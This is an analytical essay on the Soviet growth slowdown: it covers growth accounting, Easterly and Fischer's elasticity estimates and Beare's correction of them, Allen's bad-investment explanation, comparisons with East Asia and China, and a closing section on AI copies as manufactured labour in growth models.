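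Singapore is hard for the assimilation camp to explain. It welcomed foreign firms more than almost any other country, and Fernald and Neiman find that this did not raise its level of technology. Openness may have kept Singapore near the efficiency of the foreign firms from the start, without making it more efficient each year. This is a guess, but it would fit both Young's estimates and Singapore's high income.

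Exports also delay diminishing returns. When a closed economy doubles its capital per worker, it has to use everything the new machines make at home, and the return on capital falls. An open economy can move workers from sewing shirts to building ships and sell the ships abroad at the world price. Fernald and Neiman find some support for this in most of the tigers, where capital's share of production costs rose as industry shifted towards goods that need a lot of machinery. The Soviet Union traded little with market economies, so it mostly lacked this option.

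Selling abroad also forces a firm to match its competitors' prices and quality, which gives it a reason to scrap old machines. A Soviet factory could usually sell whatever it made. The average age of Soviet industrial equipment rose from 8.3 years in 1970 to 10.3 in 1989, and machines stayed in use for 24 to 28 years, although the official norm was 13. Popov estimates that repairs took more than a third of annual investment. Machine-building had only 63 workers for every 100 machines. Much of the extra capital counted in growth accounting for the Soviet Union in these years was old equipment or had nobody to run it.

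Growth accounting can also understate what technology contributes, a point economists have made for decades and Felipe and McCombie repeat. If inputs account for 75 percent of a country's growth, the country would not necessarily have grown 75 percent as fast without new technology, because firms would have had much less reason to invest. A Korean shipyard buys more cranes because it has learned to build ships that sell. Soviet planners could order investment whether or not it was profitable, so the split between inputs and efficiency may be more accurate for the Soviet Union.

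Krugman's argument therefore supports only the claim that growth based on rising employment, schooling and investment shares has to slow when these stop rising. People often read more into it, but such growth need not end in stagnation or at a low income. The Soviet economy stagnated because its TFP had also stopped growing, while its efficiency was still far below the West's.

### China

Krugman was less sure about China, where growth was very fast and the statistics were poor. The government had recently admitted that some figures for foreign investment were up to six times too high. Efficiency had improved dramatically since 1978, when market reforms began, but some of that was recovery from the chaos of Mao's last years. Measured from 1964, China looked more like the tigers, with most of its growth coming from inputs. Krugman suggested a middle estimate. He calculated that if China kept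 growing by 10 percent a year, its economy would be a third larger than the American one by 2010. At 7 percent, which he thought more realistic, it would be only 82 percent as large.

The higher growth rate turned out to be much closer to what happened. According to Popov, growth stayed near 10 percent a year from 1978 to 2005, while investment rose from 30 percent of output in the early 1970s to nearly 50 percent. In 2005 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Francesco Giavazzi put TFP growth at about 3 percent a year since the reforms, though it seemed to have slowed. That would be roughly 30 percent of growth, about the same share as in the Soviet Union in the 1950s. China also had foreign help that the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1990s, foreign firms produced most of the growth in China's exports, and state-owned firms produced only about a fifth.

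China's growth has since halved. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) (2026) puts it at 5 percent in 2025, and the IMF (2025) projected 4.5 percent for 2026. Regfollower, a news site that summarised the IMF's latest review of the Chinese economy, reports that the IMF expects growth to keep slowing because the labour force is shrinking, returns on investment are falling and productivity is growing more slowly. Economists have proposed the same three causes for the Soviet slowdown. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) attributes part of the productivity problem to state-directed, debt-financed investment and excessive support for favoured industries. This resembles the case of Singapore's favoured firms, on a much larger scale.

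But the Soviet Union had widespread shortages, while China has trouble selling what it makes. Chinese consumer prices did not rise in 2025, and the broadest measure of prices kept falling. The IMF attributes this to weak demand at home, worsened by a long slump in the property market. Some of China's slowdown could therefore come from idle capacity, which lowers measured TFP. Stronger consumer spending could reverse that part, but it would not have helped a Soviet factory that lacked workers.

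China has also relied on exports, as the tigers did. Its exports have been strong, and its prices have risen more slowly than those of its trading partners, which makes its goods cheaper abroad. But Singapore could sell as much as it liked without affecting world markets, while the IMF thinks China is now too large, and trade tensions too high, for exports to sustain growth in the same way. The IMF reports excess supply in several export industries and recommends more spending by Chinese households, though it calls the measures taken so far modest.

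## Easterly and Fischer in 1995 and the error found in 2008

Easterly and Fischer (1995) estimated that Soviet TFP grew by a steady 1.1 percent or so a year from 1950 to 1987, although writers often cite the paper for the view that central planning failed to raise productivity. They did find Soviet growth dismal for a country that invested so much, but like Weitzman in 1970, they blamed a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which they put at about 0.4. In 2008 the economist Brendan Beare found a mistake in the equation behind the steady 1.1 percent. When he corrected it, the estimates again showed TFP growth falling.

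### Soviet growth compared with other countries

Soviet output per worker grew by about 2.2 percent a year over 1960–87, according to figures that Popov reprints from the study. That is not a bad rate in itself, but by 1980 the country was investing a third of its output. To judge whether this investment earned a normal return, Easterly and Fischer used a cross-country growth regression, an equation fitted to data from many countries. They took the equation from the economists Ross Levine and David Renelt, according to Saul (2017), *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, a slide presentation that re-examines the study. The equation predicts a country's growth mainly from its investment and schooling.

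Suppose that a country investing 20 percent of its output grows by 2 percent a year on average, and that each extra 10 percentage points of investment goes with 1.5 points more growth. A country that invests 30 percent and is otherwise average should grow by 3.5 percent. If it grows by only 2.2 percent, it falls short by 1.3 points. In the actual regression, the Soviet shortfall for 1960–89 was the largest in the world, and it widened over time.

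This result doesn't show why Soviet growth fell short. The equation assumes that investment has the same effect on growth everywhere, so a country can fall short because its engineers are uninventive or because it has too many machines for its workers. If hidden inflation exaggerated Soviet investment, as several Western specialists suspected, the equation predicted too much growth and the true shortfall was smaller.

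Defence spending explained little of the slowdown. In their 1994 working paper, Easterly and Fischer called the evidence that it had hurt growth tentative, and in the published article they wrote that it had contributed modestly to the slowdown. Saul describes the effect as not very significant. According to a writer quoted by Nintil, Easterly and Fischer also argued that Soviet research and development for civilian production rose substantially between 1959 and 1984. This is evidence against Allen's suggestion that the arms race caused the fall in TFP growth, but it is not decisive, because the military could have taken the best engineers and equipment even while civilian research budgets grew.

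Within the Soviet Union, the usual explanations worked better. Easterly and Fischer found that initial income, schooling, population growth and distortions between sectors explained the differences in growth between the republics fairly well.

### Steady TFP growth and a low elasticity

Many economists had blamed the slowdown on the rising ratio of capital to output. Easterly and Fischer pointed out that the ratio had risen just as fast in successful market economies. These are their figures as Popov reprints them, in percent a year. The East Asian figures are ranges because they cover different periods between 1950 and 1990.

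| | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Capital-to-output ratio | TFP, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USSR, 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| USSR, 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| USSR, 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| USSR, 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Japan | | | 2.3 to 3.2 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| South Korea | | | 2.8 to 3.7 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Taiwan | | | 2.6 to 3.1 | 1.9 to 2.4 |

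The Soviet ratio rose by about 2.4 percent a year over the whole period, near the bottom of Japan's range. With an elasticity of 1 and a capital weight of 0.4, which the Soviet TFP column implies, Soviet TFP growth falls sharply after the 1950s.

Easterly and Fischer then estimated the elasticity instead of assuming it. They fitted a CES function to the data for 1950–87 and allowed TFP to grow at a different rate in each decade. Saul reports that the elasticity was 0.37 with the CIA's data. TFP growth was 1.09 percent a year in the 1950s, 1.10 in the 1960s, 1.16 in the 1970s and 1.09 in the 1980s. They tried four datasets, and the economics blog Great Lakes Economics (2008) notes that three of them gave a low elasticity.

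This example shows how the whole slowdown can occur with steady technical progress. Saul repeated the regression with capital and labour measured relative to a base year, and got the same elasticity of 0.37. If the base year is 1950, capital's weight starts at 0.77. The table uses these numbers and the growth of capital per worker to calculate the growth of output per worker, in percent a year.

| | Contribution of capital per worker | TFP growth | Calculated growth | Actual growth |
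|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 4.69 | 1.05 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1960–69 | 2.07 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1970–79 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1980–87 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The calculated rates are within 0.1 percentage points of the actual ones in every period. Capital per worker still grew by 4 percent a year in the 1980s, but by then it added only half a percentage point to growth.

Many specialists would have been sceptical of these numbers, in which capital's weight falls from 0.77 in 1950 to about 0.09 in 1987. If the weights are shares of income, the owners of machines and buildings would have earned more than three quarters of national income in 1950 and less than a tenth in 1987. Bergson had objected to Weitzman's estimates because they implied a similar collapse in capital's share.

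Easterly and Fischer also suggested that other countries that relied on extensive growth might stagnate as the Soviet Union had. That doesn't follow from their own explanation. If a low elasticity set the Soviet Union apart from Japan and South Korea, those countries could keep adding capital with a much smaller fall in returns. Easterly and Fischer asked whether planning itself had made it harder to replace workers with machines, but didn't settle the question.

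### Beare's correction

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, traced the steady TFP growth to what he called a simple error. Easterly and Fischer had worked with the logarithm of technology, which rises by about 0.03 a year when technology improves by 3 percent a year. Each decade had its own growth rate, g, but they multiplied it by the number of years since the start of the data, t:

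logarithm of technology in year t = g × t

Suppose technology improves by 3 percent a year in the 1950s and 1 percent a year in the 1960s. In 1960 the logarithm should stand at 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 and then rise by 0.01 a year. In this equation the new rate also applies to the ten years before 1960, so the logarithm drops to 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. Technology gets 18 percent worse overnight. A correct equation starts each decade from the level that technology had reached at the end of the last one:

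logarithm of technology in year t = level at the end of the last decade + g × years since then

Soviet output did not fall by 18 percent in 1960. The faulty equation avoids such jumps only if TFP grows at nearly the same rate in every decade, which is why all four estimates came out at about 1.1 percent. The steady TFP growth was therefore largely a result of the mistake. With TFP growth nearly constant, the regression could explain the slowdown in output growth only by diminishing returns, which required a low elasticity of substitution.

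Saul gives the original and corrected results for the CIA's data. TFP growth is in percent a year.

| | Original | Corrected by Beare |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Capital share parameter | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| TFP growth, 1950–59 | 1.09 | 2.9 |
| TFP growth, 1960–69 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| TFP growth, 1970–79 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| TFP growth, 1980–87 | 1.09 | −0.14 |

With the corrected growth rates, the original equation would imply that technology fell by about 14 percent at the start of the 1960s, another 14 percent at the start of the 1970s and 20 percent in 1980.

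The correction makes slower TFP growth the main explanation of the slowdown. Growth in output per worker fell by 4.4 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1980s. Slower TFP growth accounts for none of this fall in the original estimates and for 3.0 points in the corrected ones. A Cobb-Douglas function, which sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, also gives a 3.0-point fall in TFP growth, so the corrected estimates imply that it was not far wrong.

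The corrected estimates, however, have far larger standard errors. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concluded that the data contain evidence that technical progress was slowing, but almost no information about the elasticity or capital's weight, because the errors are too large and the datasets disagree too much. Beare considered the original support for a low elasticity an artifact of the faulty trend.

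The new estimate of the elasticity, 0.75, is too imprecise to show that the elasticity was high, and a value as low as 0.4 is still possible. Some readers have nevertheless taken the correction as proof of a high elasticity. One is the writer quoted by Nintil, who also says the mistake was in the data, when it was in the equation.

### The authors' reply

In *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism as valid and helpful. They said that a modified version of their model still gave a low elasticity, and that this had doomed the Soviet strategy of growth through capital accumulation. According to Saul, they replaced the separate rates for each decade with a squared trend:

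logarithm of technology in year t = a × t + b × t²

TFP growth in year t is then approximately a + 2bt. If b is negative, TFP growth falls by the same amount every year, and technology never jumps. This fix is reasonable, but with it TFP growth declined strongly in their estimates too. The reply therefore supported the low elasticity but not constant TFP growth, the most surprising part of the 1995 article.

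So TFP growth fell in both corrected versions. Their elasticity estimates differed because one described technology with four connected straight lines and the other with a smooth curve. Economic theory gives no reason to prefer either shape, and an estimate that depends so heavily on the choice is weak evidence about Soviet factories.

### Why the Soviet record can't settle the elasticity

Even with a better trend, the estimated elasticity would depend largely on what the economist assumes about TFP. He can pick any elasticity, calculate what the CES function gives for each year's capital and labour, and divide actual output by the result. If he calls the quotient TFP, the function fits Soviet output perfectly in every year. Elasticities of 0.4 and 1 therefore fit equally well and differ only in the history of technology they imply. To choose between them, he has to assume something about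 how TFP moved, such as a constant growth rate or a smooth curve.

Great Lakes Economics preferred the CES results because the Cobb-Douglas function is a special case of the CES function. But a more general function is better only if the data can determine its extra parameter, and the Soviet data could not.

In a market economy, economists can use wages and profits to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital per worker doubles and capital's share of income falls from 40 to 30 percent. The ratio of capital's income to labour's then falls from 0.67 to 0.43, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6 if technology raised the productivity of both inputs equally. Hocke and colleagues explain that, without markets, researchers on the Soviet Union had no meaningful prices for labour and capital, so they had to estimate the production function from quantities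 alone.

In 1978 the economists Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that even good data on wages and profits over one economy's history cannot reveal both the elasticity and the bias of technical change without further assumptions about the bias. Technical change is biased if it raises the value of an extra machine by more or less than the value of an extra worker. In the example above, capital's share could also fall from 40 to 30 percent with an elasticity of 1, if new technology favoured workers.

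This is also a problem for richer, better-documented economies. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, review the research on the United States and find that estimates differ widely, both for the whole economy and for single industries. The contrast Easterly and Fischer drew with Japan and South Korea depends on reliable elasticities for both kinds of economy.

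Comparing several regions could help, because their capital per worker may grow at different rates while they use much the same technology. The World Bank's *The Soviet Economic Decline Dataset* has annual figures for the Soviet republics for 1970–90 and for the whole country for 1928–87. But an economist would have to assume that technology improved equally fast in, say, Estonia and Tajikistan, which is doubtful. The republic figures also start in 1970, so they miss the fast growth of the 1950s.

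### Estimates since 2008

The most thorough later attempt is Yasushi Nakamura's *Productivity versus elasticity* (2015), which uses a normalized CES function. This function measures output, capital and labour relative to their values at a base point, so that capital's weight has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on the units. When Saul normalized the data, the capital share parameter fell from 0.96 to 0.77, although the elasticity stayed at 0.37.

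Nakamura estimated the function in two ways, by extending the usual calculation of TFP as a remainder and by estimating the function directly with parameters that could change over time. He found an elasticity of about 0.25 and a declining trend in productivity growth, and he thought it reasonable to say that both had caused the slowdown.

These estimates imply very different returns to extra capital. When capital per worker doubles, the ratio of capital's weight to labour's falls by about a fifth if the elasticity is 0.75, by about 70 percent if it is 0.37 and by almost 90 percent if it is 0.25. Soviet capital per worker doubled almost three times between 1950 and 1987. By the end of that period, extra machines would have been nearly useless at an elasticity of 0.25 but would still have added a good deal to output at 0.75.

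The results also depend heavily on the choice of data. Saul kept the CIA's capital series but took output and labour from the Conference Board, an American research organisation that publishes historical growth figures. This raised the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.69, almost as large a change as Beare's correction had made. TFP growth fell to between 0.07 and 0.34 percent a year, which leaves hardly any technical progress even in the 1950s, when the corrected estimate is 2.9 percent.

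All these estimates use fewer than forty annual observations, and the errors in neighbouring years tend to be similar. If a function overestimates output in 1972, it probably does so in 1973 too, so the second year adds little new information and ordinary standard errors are too small. Saul notes that both Beare and Nakamura raised this problem. The nearly perfect fit of the 1995 estimates is also weak evidence that they are right, because almost any smooth function can closely fit a series that rises steadily for decades.

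Some later work assumes an answer to this question. Simon compared Soviet and American growth over 1950–90 and blamed the Soviet Union's failure mainly on inefficiency. In his standard growth model he fixed capital's weight at one third for both countries, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1. So his results can't tell us whether extra capital became less useful because it was hard to substitute for labour.

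Nakamura concluded that his results neither supported nor rejected the claim that overinvestment and a low elasticity caused the slowdown, because he was unsure how to interpret a low elasticity. Allen attributed Weitzman's estimate of 0.4 to bad investment decisions, and the same explanation could apply to Nakamura's 0.25.

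## Steel, oil and Siberia: the case for bad investment decisions

In Allen's account, Soviet managers carried out their plans, but after about 1970 the plans were wrong. By then the surplus labour was gone, and the ore, coal and oil that were cheap to reach were running out. The leaders responded by rebuilding old factories and developing Siberia, both at enormous cost. Capital kept growing fast, but output barely rose as a result.

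Allen supports this with figures for TFP growth by industry, which he calculated from official statistics using weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. The figures are percentage changes over each decade, not annual rates.

| | 1965–75 | 1975–85 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 31 | 41 | +10 |
| Electricity | 31 | 8 | −23 |
| Chemicals | 33 | 12 | −21 |
| Machine building | 15 | −2 | −17 |
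| Construction materials | 14 | −3 | −17 |
| Light industry | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Food | 10 | −7 | −17 |
| Iron and steel | 11 | −12 | −23 |
| Oil | 37 | −21 | −58 |
| Coal | 8 | −24 | −32 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| All industry | 19 | −2 | −21 |

### Steel

Soviet steel output rose from 65 million tonnes in 1960 to 155 million in 1985. Much of the increase came from eight works that the government built on new sites in the 1960s and 1970s. They averaged 7 million tonnes a year, above the roughly 6 million needed for the lowest cost per tonne. Japan also built nine new coastal works, which averaged 9 million tonnes, and became the world's most efficient producer.

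The rest of the increase came from older works. The most famous, Magnitogorsk, could make 16 million tonnes a year, but its site was congested, its equipment was obsolete and its best ore was gone. Most of the others could make only 1 to 5 million tonnes. Works built between the wars had about 90 hectares of land per million tonnes of capacity, compared with 140 at new works, so engineers had to fit new furnaces around old ones. Gosplan studies found that adding capacity at an old works cost 55 percent more than on a new site. Yet existing plants' share of the industry's investment rose from 60 percent in 1970 to 80 percent in the following decade.

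Between 1975 and 1985 the steel industry's capital grew by 55 percent, its employment by 9 percent and its output by 10 percent. The higher cost of building at old works explains only part of the gap between capital and output. If a tonne of capacity on a new site needs as much capital as the average existing tonne, 55 percent more capital should raise output by 55 percent when spent on new sites and by 35 percent when spent at old works. The rise in old works' share of investment from 60 to 80 percent explains even less, since it reduces the capacity bought per rouble by only about 9 percent.

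Some of the missing output is due to iron mines, which took 30 percent of the industry's investment. Allen also thinks managers used reconstruction money to build up reserves of machines and workers to meet future targets. Planners had no agreed staffing levels for rebuilt plants and couldn't easily measure how much capacity rebuilding had added. Plants in the Russian republic that received reconstruction money in the early 1970s raised their workforces by 18 percent while the country was short of workers.

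Popov, cited earlier on the age of Soviet machines, argues almost the opposite, that planners neglected old factories in favour of new ones. The two mostly count different things. Allen's figure for steel includes any expansion at an existing site, while Popov counts only equipment that replaced worn-out machines. A new rolling mill at Magnitogorsk that left the old one running would raise Allen's figure but not Popov's. Both can be right if planners spent heavily at old sites but scrapped very little there.

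### Ore, coal and oil

The iron mines needed so much money because the ore was getting deeper and poorer. Fifteen open pits supplied 80 percent of the growth in ore output between 1960 and 1980, and each got 5 to 12 metres deeper every year. The iron content of the ore fell from 44.5 to 34.7 percent, so a tonne of iron took 28 percent more ore to produce. In 1977 miners had to move 5 tonnes of rock for each tonne of commercial ore, and by 1982 they had to move 8.

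Coal output from the Donbass, the old mining centre in Ukraine, peaked in 1976, and planners turned to lignite in Siberia. Over 1975–85 the coal industry's capital grew by 62 percent and its employment by a quarter, but its output rose by only 4 percent.

Oil output rose by 21 percent over the same decade, although Allen writes that it fell by 21 percent. Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), which reproduces official Soviet figures, gives 490.8 million tonnes in 1975 and 595.0 million in 1985. The East German yearbook *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1987* (1987) has almost identical numbers. Allen's 21 percent is the fall in TFP. He reports that capital grew 2.42-fold and employment by a quarter, so on his weights inputs grew by about 52 percent, and 1.21 ÷ 1.52 is 0.79. If output had fallen by 21 percent, TFP would have dropped by about 48 percent.

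Even with the correct figure, the returns on oil investment got much worse. The table compares investment figures from the CIA's *Soviet Oil Production Through 1990* (1986) with the change in annual output.

| | Investment, billion roubles | Change in annual output, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 18 | +138 |
| 1976–80 | 29 | +112 |
| 1981–85 | 50 | −8 |

The average new well produced over 1,000 barrels a day in 1975 and 480 in 1980. Old wells brought up more and more water with the oil, so they needed more pumping. When the fluid was 57 percent water, the country had to lift 28.2 million barrels of it a day to get 12.1 million barrels of oil, and at 58 percent it had to lift 28.8 million. The largest field, Samotlor in western Siberia, supplied a quarter of national output at its peak in 1980 and then declined, according to the CIA's *Samotlor Oilfield*. In 1986 the agency estimated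 that the industry would need 100 billion roubles over the next five years, a tenth of all Soviet investment, just to keep output from falling by more than about 5 percent.

This money was not obviously wasted. In 1981–85 the Soviet Union produced about 22 billion barrels of oil, so it invested roughly 2.3 roubles per barrel, and a barrel sold abroad for around 30 dollars. The last few barrels cost far more than the average, but oil paid for much of the grain and machinery the country bought from the West. TFP calculations use a fixed price for oil, so they don't reflect the steep rise in world prices in the 1970s. Coal and iron ore are better examples of waste.

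The gas industry also shows that investment in Siberia could pay off. Gas output more than doubled between 1975 and 1985, from 289 to 643 billion cubic metres, and TFP rose by 41 percent. *Oil and gas developments in USSR in 1983-1985* attributes the growth in the last two years mainly to a single giant field, Urengoy in western Siberia. Part of the industry's good record is due to bookkeeping, because Soviet statisticians counted the long pipelines as transport investment.

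The government could also have reduced the demand for fuel. In 1980 the Soviet Union used 0.95 tonnes of oil equivalent for every 1,000 dollars of output, while Canada, with a similar climate, used 0.74. By 1988 Canada's figure had fallen to 0.64 and the Soviet figure had risen to 0.99. Planners had wanted to save energy since the 1970s, and they did electrify railways and build better power stations. But most factories, farms and homes had no meters, and gas meters were especially scarce just as the country was switching to gas. Higher prices did little, because the state covered many customers' losses. Allen thinks the leaders never built up a meter industry because it would have taken too long to show results.

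### Why waste looks like a low elasticity

Economists who fit a production function to data usually assume that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If they do, the data show how much output a given mix can produce. Soviet planners often didn't choose the cheapest mix, which is why Allen calls the estimated elasticity of 0.4 an illusion.

Suppose the true elasticity is 1, capital's weight is 0.33, the workforce is constant and technology never changes. Recorded capital grows by 8 percent a year. At first all of it is useful, so output grows by 0.33 × 8 = 2.6 percent. By the time capital per worker has doubled, half of the growth in capital adds nothing to output, as when a rebuilt shop makes no more steel. Useful capital now grows by 4 percent, and output by 1.3 percent. An economist who sees only recorded capital concludes that its weight has fallen from 0.33 to 0.165. The ratio of capital's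 weight to labour's has then fallen by 60 percent while capital per worker doubled, which implies an elasticity of 0.43. That is close to Weitzman's 0.40, even though the true elasticity is 1 and the slowdown comes entirely from wasted investment.

Hidden inflation in investment could produce the same illusion. Allen corrected the Soviet investment figures using an estimate of this inflation by Boris Rumer, a specialist on Soviet steel, and found that the correction made no important difference.

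The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose to 12.2 percent by 1985, but this doesn't settle the matter either. A low elasticity would produce the rise, but so would old plants staying open and keeping their workers while new plants opened. Vacancies also reflect how many workers managers wanted, and managers whose losses the state covered had little reason to want fewer.

### Mistakes or the system

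Allen blames a "failure of imagination at the top". He thinks the leaders should have closed old factories, moved the workers to new ones, used less energy and metal, and imported more. He says they acted as if the United States had rebuilt its old Midwestern steel and car plants and supplied them with ore and fuel from northern Canada, instead of buying steel and cars from Japan.

The alternative explanation is that any leaders would have made similar choices under the same rules. Suppose an old works makes steel for 120 roubles a tonne and a new one makes it for 90. In a competitive market, the price falls towards 90, the old works loses money until it closes, and its workers look for other jobs. But a Soviet ministry needed both works to meet its output target. Harrison notes that ministries never closed plants for being obsolete, and that officials were likely to take persistent losses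 as a sign that a firm needed more investment. The worst plants could therefore receive more investment without any leader deciding to waste money.

Prices based on past average costs made good choices even harder, but better information would not have been enough. Gosplan's own studies found the 55 percent penalty for building at old works, although they may have come too late to affect the main decisions. A ministry that closed a plant in response would have lost output it needed for that year's plan.

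Soviet leaders aimed to produce almost everything at home, whereas Japan had to import its ore and fuel and could buy them wherever they were cheapest. The Soviet Union could have imported more, but it would have had to pay largely with oil, so it would still have borne some of the cost of Siberian drilling.

Harrison reports that growth in the planned economies of central and eastern Europe also fell much more sharply after 1973 than growth in western Europe or the United States. These countries had their own leaders and no Siberia to develop, which suggests that the system mattered more than the judgement of Brezhnev's colleagues. But they copied many Soviet policies and depended on Soviet raw materials, so they are not fully independent cases.

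The Soviet system also made sensible investments, including the new steelworks of the 1960s, but it was much worse at stopping bad projects than at starting good ones. This weakness mattered less in the 1930s, when there were few old plants to close and plenty of spare workers.

### Effort, monitoring and coercion

Planners also had trouble finding out how hard people worked. Harrison (2001), in *Are command economies unstable?*, models a planned economy as a game between a dictator and a producer. The producer decides whether to work hard, and the dictator decides whether to pay inspectors, accountants and guards to monitor output. The dictator can't observe effort directly, so he pays bonuses for high output and imposes penalties for low output.

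Suppose a producer will work hard only if he gains at least 10 roubles by it. Under strict monitoring, he earns a bonus of 6 for working hard and avoids a fine of 5. He gains 11, so he works hard. If the fine drops to 3, he gains only 9 and stops working hard. Without monitoring, he has no reason to work hard.

The dictator makes a similar calculation. Suppose that without monitoring he would lose 20 roubles to theft and 30 to low effort. If monitoring costs 15 and bonuses cost 6, he pays 21 to save 50. This arrangement is stable even though it rests on coercion, because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. But if the cost of monitoring rises to 45, he would pay 51 to save 50, so he gives up and effort suddenly collapses.

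Harrison uses the model to explain why output per head fell by about 40 percent between 1989 and 1992. His evidence that monitoring had become more expensive is weak. Party membership rose from 3 percent of the working population in 1940 to 15 percent in 1986, but people joined the party for many reasons, and the share of public employees working in administration stayed at about 2 percent.

The model is less useful for explaining the slowdown before 1985. It covers a single period and leaves out the choice of what to build, so it can't explain bad investments directly. It does suggest one reason reconstruction went badly. Planners can compare a new steelworks' output with its design capacity, but they have no such benchmark for a half-rebuilt one, so its managers can hide spare capacity more easily. If this is right, monitoring became harder as the country moved from building new plants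 to improving old ones.

Some evidence also suggests that effort affected growth. Brezhnev's successors tightened discipline after his death in 1982, and Harrison finds that the slowdown stopped in 1983. A slowdown caused by worn-out mines or weak research would probably not have ended so quickly. But the campaign was short, and a single good year could have other causes.

### What would tell the explanations apart

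The three main explanations for the slowdown predict different things about individual industries and plants.

| | Weak innovation | Diminishing returns to capital | Bad investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that slow down | Nearly all | Those where machines per worker rose most | Those that rebuilt old plants or ran out of good deposits |
| Timing | Gradual, or sudden if research loses staff | Gradual | Soon after investment policy changes |
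| New plants on new sites | Well behind the best foreign plants | Productive if fully staffed | Productive |

Diminishing returns to capital can't fully explain the data on coal and oil. If technology doesn't get worse and doubling all inputs doubles output, then output must grow at least as fast as the slowest-growing input, whatever the elasticity of substitution. But the coal industry used 62 percent more capital and 25 percent more workers to produce only 4 percent more output. Oil output also grew more slowly than either input. Each worker and machine was producing less because the deposits were worse.

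In steel, by contrast, employment grew by 9 percent and output by 10, which is what we would expect if the elasticity was close to 0 and the number of workers limited output. So Allen's best-documented case of bad investment fits Weitzman's explanation just as well.

Allen's explanation also doesn't cover enough industries. TFP growth in electricity fell by 23 points, as much as in steel, although power stations spent much less on reconstruction and had no mines to deepen. The simple average for the eight industries other than coal, oil and steel still fell from 18 percent to 7. That is about 60 percent of the fall in the average for all eleven. These averages ignore the sizes of the industries, but they suggest a cause that affected most of them, such as weaker innovation or the shortage of workers.

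Harrison (1998), in *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985*, finds a clear break for the worse only in the 1970s, once postwar recovery was over. This suggests a new cause in that decade, and is hard to explain by diminishing returns, which should set in gradually. The exhaustion of the Donbass and the older oilfields fits the timing well, as does the transfer of researchers to the military. The switch to rebuilding old plants fits less well, because Allen dates it to the 1960s and steel productivity was still rising in the decade to 1975.

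Plant records could provide a stronger test. If new steelworks with modern equipment matched Japanese output per worker, weak technology was not the main problem in steel. If the new works stood partly idle while older ones nearby kept more people than they needed, the shortage of workers came from how planners allocated them. An economist could also re-estimate the elasticity of substitution after removing reconstruction and mining projects from the capital stock. If Allen is right, it should rise towards 1, as in Japan. If it stays near 0.4, Soviet machines were poor substitutes for workers.

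## When labour can be manufactured: AI copies, compute and the limits on inputs

In the worked example with Weitzman's production function, capital grew by 8 percent a year and labour by only 1.5, and output growth halved in 22 years. Suppose that labour had also grown by 8 percent. The weights of capital and labour always add up to 1, so:

output growth = capital's weight × 8 + labour's weight × 8 = 8 percent a year

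This holds at any elasticity of substitution and with no innovation, because the number of machines per worker never changes.

No country's workforce can grow at that pace for long, but an AI workforce might. A trained AI model is a file, and any number of computers can run copies of it at once. Each copy needs computing power, or compute, which takes chips and electricity. If AI systems and robots could do everything that workers do, a government or firm could add labour by building data centres, much as Soviet planners got steel by building mills. Today's systems cannot, so growth models with manufactured labour describe a hypothetical economy.

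Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the size of such a workforce as:

number of copies = algorithm quality × compute ÷ compute needed per copy

A data centre with 1 million units of compute can run 100,000 copies of an AI if each copy needs 10 units. Its owner can double the number of copies by doubling the chips, which is extensive growth, or by finding algorithms that need half the compute, which is intensive growth.

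Soviet output per rouble of capital kept falling, but output per unit of capital needn't fall if some of the investment produces AI workers. Suppose an economy has 3 dollars of machines and chips for each dollar of annual output, invests 30 percent of its output, and loses 3 percent of its capital a year to wear and tear. Its capital and output both grow by 0.30 ÷ 3 − 0.03 = 7 percent a year for as long as it keeps investing 30 percent. This growth depends heavily on how long the chips last, and it falls to zero if capital wears out at 10 percent a year.

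### Inputs that copying doesn't supply

An economy that builds its own workers would still need some things it can't build. Suppose one input is fixed and starts with a weight of 0.05, the weight of land in the Soviet calculations, while all the others grow by 8 percent a year. The table shows output growth, in percent a year, with Weitzman's elasticity and with an elasticity of 1.

| Other inputs, as a multiple of the start | Year | Fixed input's weight, elasticity 0.403 | Output growth, elasticity 0.403 | Output growth, elasticity 1 |
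|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.13 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.29 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 27 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 36 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 7.6 |

With the low elasticity, output can never exceed about seven and a half times its starting level. If the other inputs doubled every year, the economy would get close to that ceiling within about four years instead of 36.

Factories can make more chips, so chips aren't a fixed input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) analyses better software, chip technology and chip production as feedback loops that AI could drive. But a chip factory takes years to build, so AI systems probably couldn't raise the supply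 of chips much in their first year of trying.

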